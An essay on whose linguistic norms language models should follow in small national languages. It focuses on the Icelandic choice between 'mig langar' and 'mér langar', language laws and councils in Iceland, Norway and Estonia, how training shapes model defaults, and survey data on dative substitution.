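# Whose linguistic norms should language models follow in small national languages

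## Linguistic norms, language councils and a model's defaults

Icelandic, Estonian and Basque are small national languages, meaning that each has few speakers and is a main or official language of a country or self-governing region. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write all three. Speakers of each language disagree about some words and constructions, and a model has to produce one form or another. Many of these countries have a language council, a public body that advises on the language or sets its standard. Iceland has had one since 1964, according to the anniversary issue of the council's journal, *Málfregnir* (Íslensk málnefnd, 2024).

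A 2011 act makes Icelandic the national and official language of Iceland, according to Íslensk málnefnd's *Íslensk málstefna 2021–2030* (2021). *Icelandic in social and digital upheaval* reports that about 340,000 people speak the language and that its regional dialects hardly differ. There are therefore no rival regional standards, and disputes about good Icelandic are mostly about differences between the written standard and everyday speech.

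Suppose a user asks a model to translate "I want coffee" into Icelandic. Icelanders use two versions with the verb *langa*, "to long for": *mig langar í kaffi* and *mér langar í kaffi*. Both mean the same thing and translate word for word as "me longs in coffee". *Mig* is the accusative of "I", *mér* is the dative, and the verb stays in the third person singular with either, as *Dative and Nominative Substitution in Icelandic* (Nakamura 2021) shows in its gloss of the same pair with ice cream in place of coffee. The standard form uses *mig*, but many Icelanders say *mér*, a habit that linguists call dative substitution. It is popularly known as *þágufallssýki*, "dative sickness". *Um méranir* (1982), a study of how old and how widespread the habit is, replaced that name with the milder *mérun*.

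A model could give both forms with a note, which may be the best answer for a curious learner. In a letter, a subtitle or a shop's chatbot, it has to use one. A model's default is the form it produces when the user has not asked for a particular one.

### Usage norms, the standard and purism

A usage norm is a form that a community of speakers regularly uses and accepts, even if nobody has written it down. In Icelandic, *mér langar* and *mig langar* are both usage norms. An official standard is the narrower set of forms laid down in spelling rules, dictionaries and grammars that an authorised body issues or endorses. *Versteasch du mi?* (Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi, 2026), a paper on language models and dialects, draws on earlier sociolinguistic work to distinguish the two by enforcement, since institutions such as schools uphold a standard while ordinary conventions keep changing.

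Kristinsson (2019), in *Um greiningu á málstöðlun og málstefnu*, applies to Icelandic the German linguist Ulrich Ammon's model of four forces that together determine what counts as standard. These are reference works, people with the power to correct others (teachers, copy editors, office superiors), writers and newsreaders whose language others imitate, and linguists whose criticism of the reference works might change the next edition. According to Ammon, the four keep influencing each other, so the standard is never fully settled. No school or broadcaster appointed the chatbot that drafts letters and corrects essays, but it does some of the work he assigned to teachers and newsreaders.

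The Icelandic standard is hard to define because much of it is unwritten. In *Vandalaust mál?*, Eiríkur Rögnvaldsson, a retired professor of Icelandic, describes it as unofficial and little changed in a century. Writers pick it up as a feeling for what is right, mainly by reading texts that follow it. Rögnvaldsson recalls that around 1980 students would ask him whether some disputed form was "allowed now". They seemed to imagine an authority, perhaps the language council, that could permit or forbid such forms. He always replied that he did not know who that would be.

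In 1986 a committee appointed by the education minister proposed that language is right if it agrees with usage and wrong if it goes against usage. The committee added that one person's habit does not make a usage, and that there could still be reason to rank one usage above another and to discourage new ones. Rögnvaldsson accepts the criterion and asks whether two, ten or fifty speakers would be enough to make a usage. He does not think this difficulty is serious, and for *mér langar* it is not, since so many people say it. *Mér langar* is therefore correct Icelandic by the 1986 criterion but a mistake by the unwritten standard, and Rögnvaldsson expects that a university teacher who declared it acceptable would still provoke a row.

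His other examples include *vegna lagningu* for the standard *vegna lagningar* ("because of the laying", with a different case ending) and *ég er ekki að skilja þetta* for *ég skil þetta ekki* ("I don't understand this"). For "both the concerts" he offers two possible standard forms, but he wonders who says either and can't settle on one. A developer who wants to "follow the standard" can therefore consult reference works for spelling and much of the inflection, but must rely almost entirely on the texts themselves for the rest.

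People often confuse purism, the policy of keeping foreign words and constructions out of a language, with correctness. Its main instrument in Iceland is coining words from native material to avoid loanwords. The standard example is *tölva*, "computer". According to Wiktionary's *tölva*, the scholar Sigurður Nordal coined it in 1965 from *tala*, "number", and *völva*, "prophetess". It displaced earlier proposals such as *rafreiknir*, but some speakers say *talva*, which the same entry marks as erroneous.

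New words and loanwords together make up 10 to 20 percent of the words in recent Icelandic books, magazines and newspapers, according to an admittedly unscientific tally in *Nýyrði* (2022), a column in Iceland's medical journal. The column counts as new any word that medieval Icelandic lacked or that has since taken on a new meaning. Purism doesn't settle the choice between *mig* and *mér* in the coffee sentence, because both are native forms. A model could use coined words throughout and still get the case "wrong" every time, or use loanwords and always get it "right".

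### How Iceland acquired a standard

For most of its history, Icelandic changed without much comment. There was no norm, and nobody spoke of "right" or "wrong" language, according to *Íslenska er alls konar* (Rögnvaldsson, 2025). The written standard took shape in the 19th century. Rögnvaldsson credits the groundwork to the Danish linguist Rasmus Rask, to Sveinbjörn Egilsson, who translated Homer, and to the circle around the journal *Fjölnir*, which campaigned for a purer Icelandic in the 1830s and 1840s. The Reykjavík Grammar School then taught the standard to the country's future officials. Its Icelandic teacher, Halldór Kr. Friðriksson, published a grammar in 1861 and stayed at the school for 47 years. When he retired, all but one of Iceland's officials had been his pupils, according to *Socio-Syntactic Variation and Change in Nineteenth-Century Icelandic* (Viðarsson, 2019). Compulsory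 schooling for children aged 10 to 14 followed in 1907 and spread the idea of right and wrong forms to everybody. Björn Guðfinnsson's school grammar of 1938 completed the standard, and from about 1940 most Icelanders learned their grammar from it.

Viðarsson doubts the usual account, in which the reformers restored the language of the medieval sagas. An often-cited example is the noun *læknir*, "doctor". Grammars from early in the century give the genitive as *læknirs*, Friðriksson's gives only the Old Norse *læknis*, and *læknis* is standard now. But a study of private letters by people with little schooling, which Viðarsson reports, found that the old inflection had never died out and that the newer one survives to this day. The school had strengthened a form that was already in use. In his own material, on other points of grammar, Viðarsson found that newspapers and school essays moved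 towards the standard while private letters lagged well behind. Even Friðriksson, the standard's chief enforcer, used constructions in letters to a friend that he struck out in his pupils' essays. From early on, then, the standard applied to public writing. This matters for a language model, which may have to write both a ministry's press release and a text message to somebody's sister.

Standards for good vocabulary have also changed since the teachers' time. Viðarsson counted 369 corrections of grammar and word choice in samples of the school's essays from 1847 to 1890. Of these, 120 concerned vocabulary, and in 88 of those the word the teacher rejected would be acceptable in standard writing today.

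### The form problem and the domain problem

In a 2001 article that Rögnvaldsson quotes, Kristján Árnason, a linguist who then chaired the language council, separated two problems. The form problem is the choice of a standard, which determines what counts as right or fitting. The domain problem is where people use the language at all alongside other languages, above all English. The choice between *mig* and *mér* is a form problem, while the domain problem includes whether an Icelander can order coffee in Icelandic, from a waiter or a machine. Kristján had no doubt that the domain problem would be the main concern of the new century. Rögnvaldsson agrees, arguing that if Icelandic loses to English and becomes a museum piece, the form problem disappears. He wants people who care about Icelandic to stop spending their energy on complaints about "dative sickness".

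If he is right, a model's choice of pronoun matters far less than whether a usable Icelandic model exists. The same reasoning led the Icelandic government and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to work together. OpenAI's account of the partnership, *Government of Iceland*, describes the work as a way to keep Icelandic the country's default language as life becomes more digital.

Still, nobody can use a model to solve the domain problem and leave the form problem for later, because even the model's first Icelandic sentence involves a choice of forms. The two problems may also affect each other. Rögnvaldsson worries that young people could come to find Icelandic old-fashioned, and a chatbot that sounded like a schoolbook from 1940 probably wouldn't help. But if teachers and civil servants found a chatbot's Icelandic careless, schools and offices might never adopt it. Both are guesses about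 how people would react.

### Where a default comes from

Kristinsson (2001) held in *Málrækt* that every language community has a language policy, written or unwritten. A model's default amounts to an unwritten policy. Four parties can shape it: whoever assembles the training text, whoever judges the model's answers in training, whoever writes its standing instructions, and the user.

**Training text.** In the first and largest stage of training, software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. The model learns to continue a text the way similar texts continue. Suppose a model is asked to say "I want coffee" in Icelandic and gives *mig* a probability of 70 percent and *mér* 30 percent. If the software always picks the likeliest token, every user gets *mig*. If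 it draws at random in those proportions, about three users in ten get *mér*. The more common form in the training text can therefore become the only form in the output, even if nobody decided that it should.

The mix of texts therefore matters a great deal. Proofread newspapers make *mig* more likely, and unedited comment threads presumably make it less likely. Platzgummer and colleagues report the linguist Britta Schneider's argument that standard languages and mass schooling made language models possible by together producing enough uniform text to model statistically. That would give the standard an advantage. But Platzgummer and colleagues also point out that more people regard the standard as the best language than use it, so models could reinforce other forms if those are more frequent.

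In a talk on the history of Icelandic language data, Steingrímsson (2025) listed the original reasons for building the Icelandic Gigaword Corpus, the largest collection of Icelandic text: linguistic research, dictionaries, speech recognition and other tools. The list did not include text-generating models, and the people who collected the text were not thinking about whose norms such models would follow.

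English also influences a model's defaults. OpenAI acknowledged that most of its training text was in English and other major languages, and that GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, wrote Icelandic with grammatical errors and "translationese". Translationese carries the wording and structure of another language, and follows neither the standard nor any group's usage norm.

In preference training, which follows the first stage, developers adjust the model to favour answers that people or an automatic scorer rated higher. For GPT-4's Icelandic, OpenAI says that the model produced four answers to a question, and a tester chose the best and edited it into an ideal one. The company then trained the model further on those choices and edits. *Búa slæm gögn til vonda gervigreind*, a set of slides from Ský, the Icelandic computing society, describes a more direct method that raises the probability of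 the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one without a separate scoring model. Under either method, testers who consistently prefer *mig langar* will make *mér langar* rarer. Developers can also replace the tester with a grammar checker, and the effect then depends on whose grammar the checker contains.

The instruction to pick the best answer does not tell testers to separate correcting errors from choosing between forms that native speakers use. In one of OpenAI's published examples, the model wrote *fersk hrein vindur*, "fresh clean wind", with feminine adjectives on a masculine noun, and the corrected version has *ferskur hreinn vindur*. No group of native speakers uses the first version, so the correction doesn't favor one group's usage over another's. Changing *mér langar* to *mig langar* would look the same on the tester's screen, but the tester would be rejecting a form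 that a large part of the population uses. OpenAI describes teaching the model "proper Icelandic grammar" but gives no rule for forms on which Icelanders differ.

**Standing instructions.** The company that makes a model, or a business or public body that builds a service on it, can write instructions that the model receives before every conversation. A schoolbook publisher might tell it to write *mig* with *langa*, and a games company might ask for the Icelandic of teenagers. Such an instruction costs almost nothing and takes effect at once, whereas retraining is slow and expensive. But a model can follow "write standard Icelandic" only as well as it learned the standard in training, and nobody can spell out in an instruction a standard that speakers know mostly by feel.

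A user can override the model's default by asking for the form people actually say, or for the one a teacher would accept. But requests also carry hints that the user did not intend as instructions. When OpenAI's testers asked GPT-4 who was president, it named the president of Iceland if they asked in Icelandic and the president of the United States if they asked in English. A message full of colloquial forms may similarly lead a model to reply with colloquial forms.

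Leaving the matter to users assumes they know there is a choice. Someone who has just moved to Reykjavík and asks how to say "I want coffee" will repeat whatever the model answers, so the default is in practice their only option. A stigmatised form could do them some harm. Rögnvaldsson notes that people in Iceland sometimes use flaws in an immigrant's language to dismiss what the immigrant is arguing.

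### Why the choice weighs more in a small language

Models have defaults in English too, but a model that writes "who" where a strict grammarian would write "whom" does English no visible harm. Icelandic has much less other writing to offset a model's habits.

One reason is the amount of text. Menningar- og viðskiptaráðuneytið's *Íslenska aðferðin* (2024), a policy paper from Iceland's culture ministry, attributes the dominance of English and a few other big languages in AI to the enormous amount of training text available in them. The Gigaword Corpus has grown to just over 2.5 billion words, five times its original target, according to Steingrímsson. Developers train large models on trillions of words, so the whole corpus would be well under one percent of the total. With so little Icelandic in the training data, including or leaving out one large source, such as a newspaper archive or a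 discussion forum, could shift the balance between two competing forms.

Small languages are also at a disadvantage when software splits text into tokens, because it does so according to what is frequent in the training text. Platzgummer and colleagues give the example of *ionchomharthú*, the Irish word for "tokenization", which one widely used model breaks into five pieces that ignore the word's actual parts, while the English word splits neatly into two. Many disputed forms in Icelandic, such as *lagningu* and *lagningar*, differ only in their endings, which are harder to learn when words are split in the wrong places.

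A handful of general-purpose models, nearly all from foreign companies, serve the whole country, so one adjustment to one of them reaches every Icelander who uses it. Icelandic media were once similarly concentrated. When Rögnvaldsson began teaching, Iceland had one radio channel, one television station and five daily newspapers, and practically everything that people heard or read in them followed the standard. But those outlets had Icelandic editors and proofreaders who had learned the standard at school. According to Rögnvaldsson, there are now fewer newspapers and less proofreading, anyone can publish online, and nobody has the personal authority that Björn Guðfinnsson and a few other grammarians once had.

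For GPT-4, a team of 40 volunteers assembled by the Icelandic language technology company Miðeind played the corresponding role. OpenAI reported that preference training gave results with as few as 100 examples, whereas an earlier attempt to train GPT-3 on 300,000 had been disappointing. GPT-4 was a far stronger model to begin with, so the comparison overstates the method's advantage, but if 100 examples can change a model's Icelandic, so can the tastes of whoever writes them. Correction can also miss errors. OpenAI's page labels the answer about fresh clean wind as corrected for grammar and spelling, without naming the corrector, but the answer still contains *nægur klætt*, "enough dressed", which has an adjective where Icelandic needs an adverb.

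## What laws and language councils prescribe

Developers who don't want a few testers' taste to decide a model's Icelandic will find little help in the law. Icelandic law has many provisions on when people must use Icelandic but very few on which forms they must use. For example, neither the language act nor the official spelling rules settle the choice between *mig langar* and *mér langar*.

### Iceland's language act and spelling rules

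Alþingi, the Icelandic parliament, made Icelandic the official language in *Lög um stöðu íslenskrar tungu og íslensks táknmáls* (2011). The act requires the authorities to make sure that people can use Icelandic in every area of national life. Article 8 lists those who must work in Icelandic: Alþingi, the courts, state and local government, schools at every level and other institutions that provide public services. Companies and private individuals are not on the list. In Menningar- og viðskiptaráðuneyti's *Áform um lagasetningu* (2024), a consultation paper on amending the act, officials concluded that the act binds only public bodies.

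Article 10 is the only one about the quality of the language. It requires whatever the state and the municipalities write, or have others write for them, to be *vandað, einfalt og skýrt* (careful, simple and clear). A chatbot that answers questions for a town council would presumably have to meet that requirement. But the act does not define the three adjectives, and the nonstandard *mér langar* is as simple and clear as the standard *mig langar*. Whether the act rules it out therefore depends on whether "careful" means "in line with the standard". Linguists have discussed how the three words might be defined, for instance in the article *Good, simple and clear* (2014).

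The act also sets out the job of the language council, Íslensk málnefnd. A minister appoints its 16 members for four years. Most of the seats go to nominees of bodies such as the state broadcaster, the National Theatre, the writers' union and the universities, and one goes to a representative of immigrants. Language technology companies have no seat. According to the ministry's paper, nobody has asked the nominating bodies to pick people with expert knowledge of Icelandic. The council advises the government, proposes a language policy to the minister and passes a yearly resolution on the state of the language. It may also point out good and bad uses of Icelandic in public, but it cannot order anyone to change their wording.

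Íslensk málnefnd has used that right since 2011 to write to institutions and companies about signs, brochures and similar material. In its 2025 resolution, the council reported that many of the letters got little or no answer. The act sets no fines and does not specify what the council should do next. The council posts its letters online, but says this has had a limited deterrent effect. In its programme for 2024–2027, it remarked that a language law without penalties does not have the same standing as tax law or traffic law, and asked whether it should.

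The spelling rules are the nearest thing Iceland has to a binding standard. The council drafts them, the minister issues them, and any fundamental change needs the minister's consent. The current spelling rules date from 2016 and the punctuation rules from 2018. They can be very exact. Íslensk málnefnd (2016) prescribes a capital letter for *Mars* and *Venus* but a small one for *sól*, "sun", and notes that the words for heaven and hell customarily take small letters too. Sigtryggsson (2021) reports in *Nogle tanker om normering og den islandske retskrivningsordbog* that a new digital edition of the official spelling dictionary came out in connection with the 2016 rules. A developer can turn rules like these into a test for a model, but they don't help with the choice between *mig* and *mér*, because neither is a misspelling.

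The ministerial notices that introduced the spelling rules require schools and public bodies, but nobody else, to follow them. The council said in its 2025 resolution that it was unclear whether they do, and that no ministry checks.

In its consultation paper, Iceland's culture ministry asked the public what the official standard is, apart from spelling, and whether it consists of the spelling rules, the notices in the official gazette, the spelling dictionary, the language website málið.is, or all of these. Some of the questions may have been rhetorical, but if the ministry in charge of Icelandic has to ask, foreign developers can't be blamed for not knowing.

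In the same paper, officials raised questions close to the issue of language models. They asked which rules should apply to translations into Icelandic, whether in books, streaming subtitles, operating systems or apps. They also asked whether everyone should have to follow the standard, or at least everyone who accepts public grants, and how anybody could monitor compliance. The ministry planned to publish a bill in the autumn of 2024, but a year later the council was still calling for a revision of the act. Þorláksson (2026), in *Boðar fyrstu lögin og reglurnar gagnvart gervigreind*, reports that in September 2026 the minister for culture, innovation and universities announced new laws on artificial intelligence for the coming winter. The minister said they were needed to get a grip on a technology that keeps changing, which is a separate concern from the quality of Icelandic.

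### The council's policy for 2021–2030

Where the law sets no rule, a developer could still choose to follow the council's advice, which many people would expect to produce a strict, purist model. In *National language policy and planning in Iceland*, Kristinsson calls purism in grammar, spelling and vocabulary a cornerstone of traditional Icelandic language culture, and the council grew out of that tradition. It began as a university committee for coining words and kept that task until 2006, when the Árni Magnússon Institute, the state's research institute for Icelandic, took it over. The council's first chairman, Halldór Halldórsson, told an interviewer in 1965 that slovenly pronunciation was spreading like wildfire and called for firm action.

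The policy that Íslensk málnefnd issued in 2021 has a very different tone. The council wants Icelanders to preserve the language but also to adapt it, deliberately and systematically, to new conditions, and it concludes that the standard has to change too. According to the accompanying report, the standard has not kept up with recent decades of change in Icelandic society. If it doesn't change, the gap between it and ordinary usage will widen, and the council, like Rögnvaldsson, worries that this could put young people off Icelandic.

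The council wants to keep the standard but change how people learn it. It sees teaching careful language that fits the standard as natural, and accepts that the standard will always be more conservative than everyday speech. It says teachers should present standard forms as an addition to the language their pupils already have, useful on certain occasions, as other social conventions are. Pupils should also learn how writing differs from speech and how to suit their style to the situation.

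The council recommends that speakers coin new words, revive old ones or give them new meanings, and borrow from other languages as needed, as long as they adapt the loans to Icelandic. The accompanying report mentions both forming words from native material and fitting foreign words to Icelandic inflection and sounds, without ranking them. *Bíll*, "car", is an adapted loan that came from Danish and takes ordinary Icelandic endings. A model therefore follows the council's advice whether it writes *bíll* or the native compound *bifreið*, but not if it uses English words unchanged.

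The council does ask for particular words in one area, the terms for social groups. It wants people to use the terms that the groups themselves prefer, even if that means giving up an established expression. Neither purism nor the traditional standard would give a writer a reason to do this.

In the policy's most unusual passages, the council asks people not to judge what others say by the quality of their language. It wants everyone who speaks Icelandic to have a voice, including those who have not fully mastered it. It advises adults to listen to what children say and not find fault with how they say it, and it says pupils and school staff should not measure language skills in terms of right and wrong. The council accepts calling a form appropriate or inappropriate, but sees no need to press the terms "right" and "wrong" on children or the general public. It argues that complaints about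 bad Icelandic are often directed at the youngest speakers and at foreigners learning the language, and may discourage both groups from using it.

If a teenager asked a chatbot to check a message containing *mér langar*, a chatbot following this policy would not mark it as an error. It might mention that *mig langar* is the usual form in a job application, but it would leave the pronoun alone in a note to a friend. The advice to suit your style to the occasion is sound, but it helps less when the teenager asks the chatbot to write the message from scratch, because the chatbot then has to pick a form and often doesn't know the occasion.

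The council is more demanding about published text. It encourages the media to adopt style policies and give their staff access to language advice and proofreading, and it wants foreign streaming services to supply careful Icelandic subtitles. The council finished the policy in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, and did not have to decide how to treat chatbots' answers, which fall somewhere between conversation and publication. The policy's five points on language technology cover matters such as continuing the government's technology programme, supporting start-ups and making dictionaries available online, but not which linguistic forms the technology should produce.

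The policy also has little legal weight. Alþingi adopted Iceland's first language policy in 2009, but the timeline in *Mál með vexti* (Stjórnarráð Íslands, 2024), a government publication on Icelandic, lists the 2021 policy only as the council's own revision. The council complained in 2024 that the administration had still not followed up on the 2021 policy. The ministry judged its own record more favourably and named the policy as part of the basis for an action plan of 22 measures, which Alþingi approved in May 2024.

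The council has been slow to act on its central claim that the unofficial written standard has to change. Its programme for 2024–2027, which came three years after that claim, mentions a debate over whether the standard is too archaic. The council notes there that every society has some idea of careful language, which must not drift too far from general usage. It then asks whether it should press for work on renewing the standard, together with the Árni Magnússon Institute and others. Developers therefore have no renewed standard to follow yet.

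### The 2025 resolution

In September 2025 the council listed six priorities for regulation. The first was to examine whether the constitution, which does not currently mention Icelandic, should protect it (Iceland Monitor, *Proposal to explore constitutional protection for the Icelandic language*, 2025). The council also wanted to widen the scope of the 2011 act, write guidelines on the use of foreign languages in Iceland, sharpen the rule on advertising, and supervise public language jointly with Neytendastofa, the consumer agency. These five priorities concern whether people use Icelandic at all, which Kristján Árnason called the domain problem. The sixth, an administrative change that would make the Árni Magnússon Institute responsible for the spelling rules, is the only one that concerns the form of the language.

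The advertising rule does bind private companies. Under a 2005 law on marketing, advertisements aimed at Icelandic consumers must be in Icelandic, and Neytendastofa can fine offenders. The agency did little about it until it agreed on a campaign with the ministry in November 2023. It then checked 83 restaurants. At 36 of them, the menu was not displayed or was displayed only in English, and 18 of those put up a menu in Icelandic after the agency followed up. So the rule works, at least when the agency enforces it. But it requires only Icelandic, not standard grammar, so a restaurant poster with the nonstandard *mér langar í pítsu*, written by a chatbot, would comply.

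In its 2024 paper, the ministry suggested replacing the council with a stronger, five-member *Íslenskuráð*, which might examine possible breaches of the advertising rule and refer them to the consumer agency. Even this body would have policed the choice of language more than the choice of linguistic forms.

Foreign companies are harder to regulate. In its 2021 report, the council states that Icelandic law does not extend to foreign streaming services and hopes that public opinion will persuade them to offer Icelandic. It gives the example of Disney+, which responded quickly when Lilja Alfreðsdóttir, then culture minister, wrote in early 2021 to ask for Icelandic dubbing and subtitles. This one case is weak evidence that persuasion works in general, but it shows what a small country can try when it has no law to rely on.

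### Norway: two standards and a rule for health care

Norway's standard is much more explicit than Iceland's, and more permissive. Norwegian has two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk, and the state treats them as equal. "I" is *jeg* in Bokmål and *eg* in Nynorsk. Each standard also contains optional forms. In Bokmål, for example, "the book" can be *boka* or *boken*. Norwegian authorities have often approved both forms in cases where Icelandic tradition approves one and treats the other as a mistake.

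The Language Council of Norway (Språkrådet) administers the spelling of the two standards and approves dictionaries for schools. Like its Icelandic counterpart, it is an advisory body, but it also supervises compliance with the rules on language in public bodies, which are now in the Language Act of 2021. In its annual report for 2022, Språkrådet explained that the act was the first law to make Norwegian the national language and that it obliges public bodies to write clearly, correctly and with the recipient in mind. "Correctly" is easier to apply than Iceland's *vandað*, since Norway has official rules for both spelling and inflection.

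State employees have less freedom than other Norwegians. They must follow the official norms at work, and in 1981 the parliament, Stortinget, decided that the state should keep to the so-called textbook standard. According to the Language Council of Norway's *Language usage in Norway's civil service*, which describes the rules before the present Language Act, this decision in principle reduced state employees' choice of forms. For private citizens, the emphasis is on linguistic freedom, which Stortinget's committee report on the act, *Innst. 253 L*, describes as the chance for individuals to express themselves in their first language and in Norwegian.

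*Lovvedtak 117*, passed by the Norwegian parliament (Stortinget) in 2025 and in force since July that year, tightened the duties of state bodies. They must now require their employees to write both Bokmål and Nynorsk, except for those who never had lessons in the second standard at school. The recipient of certain documents can complain if an agency used the wrong standard, and demand a new version. Icelanders have no comparable right to complain about a ministry's grammar. The Norwegian right covers only the choice between the two standards, so somebody who prefers *boka* cannot use it against an agency that wrote *boken*.

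Helsedirektoratet, Norway's Directorate of Health, derived a requirement for language models from these duties. Because public bodies have to follow the official orthography of Bokmål and Nynorsk, it concluded that a language model for public health and care services must master both standards within that orthography. The directorate adds that models "should" also be able to handle variation within each standard. This is weaker than a "must", and "handle" is vague. A model that understood both *boka* and *boken* but always wrote *boken* could arguably meet this demand.

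The directorate also wants models to adjust their choice of words to the reader, so that a patient and a specialist do not get the same text, and to follow Norwegian norms of politeness and tone. It wants speech-to-text models to handle dialects. Helsenorge's *Scope of the language policy* gives an idea of how much text is involved, since the public health website applies its policy on Bokmål and Nynorsk to every article, form and self-service tool.

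The directorate notes that Norwegian health workers use Norwegian, Greek and Latin medical terms side by side, as well as Latin terms in Norwegian spelling. It wants models to use the established terms and warns against inventing literal translations where the profession already has a word.

The guidelines of Norway's language council, Språkrådet, said that it should always follow the principles in the book *Lånte fjører eller bunad* ("Borrowed feathers or national costume") when giving an imported word a Norwegian spelling. In a consultation paper on revising the guidelines, the council admitted that its expert committee and its board had found this hard to do in full. In these cases the council was deciding how to spell a borrowed word, not whether to allow it, so a developer who avoided loanwords in order to follow the council would be stricter than the council is.

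The health requirement also shows how a national rule can affect a foreign company without binding it. The Language Act doesn't stop an American firm from offering Norwegians a chatbot that misspells Nynorsk. But a public hospital is responsible for its own texts, so it has good reason to refuse such a model. The firm must then improve its Nynorsk or do without the hospital's business. How well this works depends on how much the firm wants Norwegian hospitals as customers and whether a competitor can do better.

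### Countries that bind private companies

Norway and Iceland are typical in confining most duties to the public sector. Helga G. Bjarnadóttir compared the language laws of 15 European countries for the 2025 issue of the journal of Íslensk málnefnd, the Icelandic language council. Seven of the countries have a dedicated language act. All seven acts bind public bodies, but only France's places more than a few duties on private parties. Bjarnadóttir picked countries that Iceland often compares itself with and whose languages and alphabets she could work with. This left out Estonia and Lithuania, which both go further than Iceland.

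France's Toubon law requires French in education, at work, in commerce and in public bodies. According to the Icelandic ministry's 2024 paper, it also has provisions on French in operating systems and other software. Its main purpose is to give citizens equal access to information, and the ministry stressed that it protects the existence of French, not its purity. Bjarnadóttir notes that such a broad law can clash with freedom of expression and freedom of trade, which may limit how far it applies in practice. Lithuania has a narrower rule that requires information about goods and services to be in Lithuanian from 2026.

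A chatbot could satisfy rules like these with clumsy French or Lithuanian, as long as customers could understand it. But according to the Icelandic ministry, Estonia's language act requires organizations to follow the official standard as well as use Estonian. The act covers private as well as public bodies, with lighter duties for the private ones, so a company could, at least in principle, break the law by using nonstandard Estonian and not only by using another language. The Icelandic council has named Estonia and France as countries that have used penalties and whose experience Iceland should study.

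Iceland could copy the French rule without much trouble, since any inspector can tell Icelandic from English. To copy the Estonian rule, it would first have to write down a standard that most Icelanders know only by feel, and an official would have to decide whether that standard allows *mér langar*.

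## How speakers use the language and what they think of its norms

If neither the law nor the language council settles the choice between *mig langar* and *mér langar*, a developer could go by what Icelanders say. Linguists have surveyed usage since 1980. Although people often complain about "dative sickness", the main finding is that most Icelanders, including most teenagers, choose the standard case with *langa* when they fill in a blank. With some other verbs, which hardly anyone complains about, the traditional form has almost disappeared.

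### Dative substitution since 1980

The linguist Ásta Svavarsdóttir carried out the first systematic survey in 1980–81, testing about 200 children aged 11 in 11 schools, and published it in 1982. Jóhannes Gísli Jónsson and Þórhallur Eythórsson repeated her test in 2001 with about 850 children of the same age in 20 schools. *Variation in oblique subject constructions in Insular Scandinavian* (Eythórsson and Thráinsson 2017) describes the test, in which children read a story with gaps in it. In the 2001 version, a girl called Rakel wakes up early and sees that "___ lacks her mobile phone", and the children had to fill the gap with one of the four case forms of "she". The standard answer is the accusative *hana*, and the dative is *henni*.

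Between 2005 and 2007, Höskuldur Thráinsson led a broader survey of variation in Icelandic syntax, which covered four age groups and included an almost identical test. The table shows the percentage of participants who chose the dative with the four verbs that all three surveys tested. All four verbs traditionally take an accusative subject.

| Verb | Age 11, 1980–81 | Age 11, 2001 | Age 15, 2005–07 | Age 20–25, 2005–07 | Age 40–45, 2005–07 | Age 65–70, 2005–07 |
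|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *langa* "want" | 31.7 | 39.8 | 35.0 | 17.6 | 9.8 | 13.2 |
| *vanta* "lack, need" | 37.4 | 45.4 | 43.7 | 35.5 | 15.5 | 13.3 |
| *dreyma* "dream" | 21.3 | 25.4 | 21.9 | 19.7 | 9.2 | 5.6 |
| *minna* "seem to remember" | 21.8 | 24.9 | 17.3 | 21.1 | 17.4 | 16.5 |
| Average | 28.1 | 33.9 | 29.5 | 23.5 | 13.0 | 12.2 |

Between 1980 and 2001 the dative became more common with all six verbs, including two that are not in the table, *gruna* "suspect" (from 22.8 to 27.2 percent) and *svíða* "smart, sting" (from 47.5 to 52.9 percent). *Svíða* is the only one of the six with which most children chose the dative. Eythórsson and Thráinsson suspect that the real increase was larger, because the 2001 sample had a bigger share of children from Reykjavík and the north-east, where the third survey found the dative least common.

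In the third survey, 15-year-olds chose the dative more than twice as often as people over 40. The 40–45-year-olds belong to the generation that Svavarsdóttir had tested as children. That generation chose the dative 28 percent of the time at 11 but only 13 percent in middle age, so many of them must have moved towards the standard. The 15-year-olds, who were born only a year or two after the children tested in 2001, also chose it somewhat less often than those children had. Linguists often read a gap between age groups as a sign of change in progress, but that reading assumes that people keep the grammar they grew up with.

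The dative spread among children up to 2001, but it is much less clear that it is spreading among adults. If each generation picks it up in childhood and later partly abandons it, the adult level could stay the same for decades. The figure of 23.5 percent for 20–25-year-olds may mean that fewer people now abandon it, or that this age group has not finished doing so.

A model that matched the adults in this survey would use the dative with *langa* between one time in ten and one time in six. If it always picked the most likely form, it would never use the dative.

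### Differences within a family and within one person

*Mér langar* is probably rarer than the table suggests, because the children in 1980 and 2001 supplied forms of "she", not "I". When Svavarsdóttir also gave her pupils a version with "I", they chose the standard accusative more often. Nowenstein (2023), in *Building yourself a variable case system*, found the same difference among 101 children aged 3 to 13 and 95 of their caregivers. Nearly half the children (48 of 99) used different cases with *langa* in a sentence about "I" and a sentence about a third person. Of these, 85 percent used the accusative for "I" (as in *mig langar*) and the dative for the third person (as in *honum langar*).

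A common explanation for the effect of grammatical person is that speakers correct themselves after hearing so many complaints about *mér langar*. Nowenstein is not convinced, because the effect also appears in informal writing and among small children. She collected examples of *langa* from blogs and Google searches, and surveyed 280 people online, for *Intra-speaker Variation in Subject Case* (2014). Her *Determining the nature of intra-speaker subject case variation* (2017) reports the same effect in Faroese.

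Both children and caregivers also leaned more towards the dative with nouns that have the same form in the nominative and the accusative, such as *stelpurnar*, "the girls", than with nouns that have different forms, such as "the boys", which is *strákarnir* in the nominative and *strákana* in the accusative. Nowenstein tentatively suggests that speakers prefer a form that is clearly not a nominative.

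In 84 pairs of child and caregiver, the caregiver's rate of traditional forms did not predict the child's, and the children used the dative more overall. But the children had picked up the finer contrasts, such as the one between "I" and "she". A model that used the dative equally often with every subject would therefore match neither the children nor their caregivers.

### Place, class and schooling

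In his talk *Icelandic Variation Projects*, Þráinsson (2010) reported that the 2001 study found the dative more often among boys and among children whose mothers had less education. It was also more common outside Reykjavík than in the city, and within the city it was more common in the newer neighbourhoods.

Ásta Svavarsdóttir had found similar differences twenty years earlier. In *Um fallnotkun með ópersónulegum sögnum* (1984), she and two colleagues, Gísli and Þórólfur, then compared the children's use of the dative with their class, sex, place of residence and school performance. Children from lower social classes tended to use more datives, with a correlation of 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect match. School performance had a stronger correlation, 0.48, with better pupils using fewer datives. Boys used more than girls, but the difference was significant only in the countryside.

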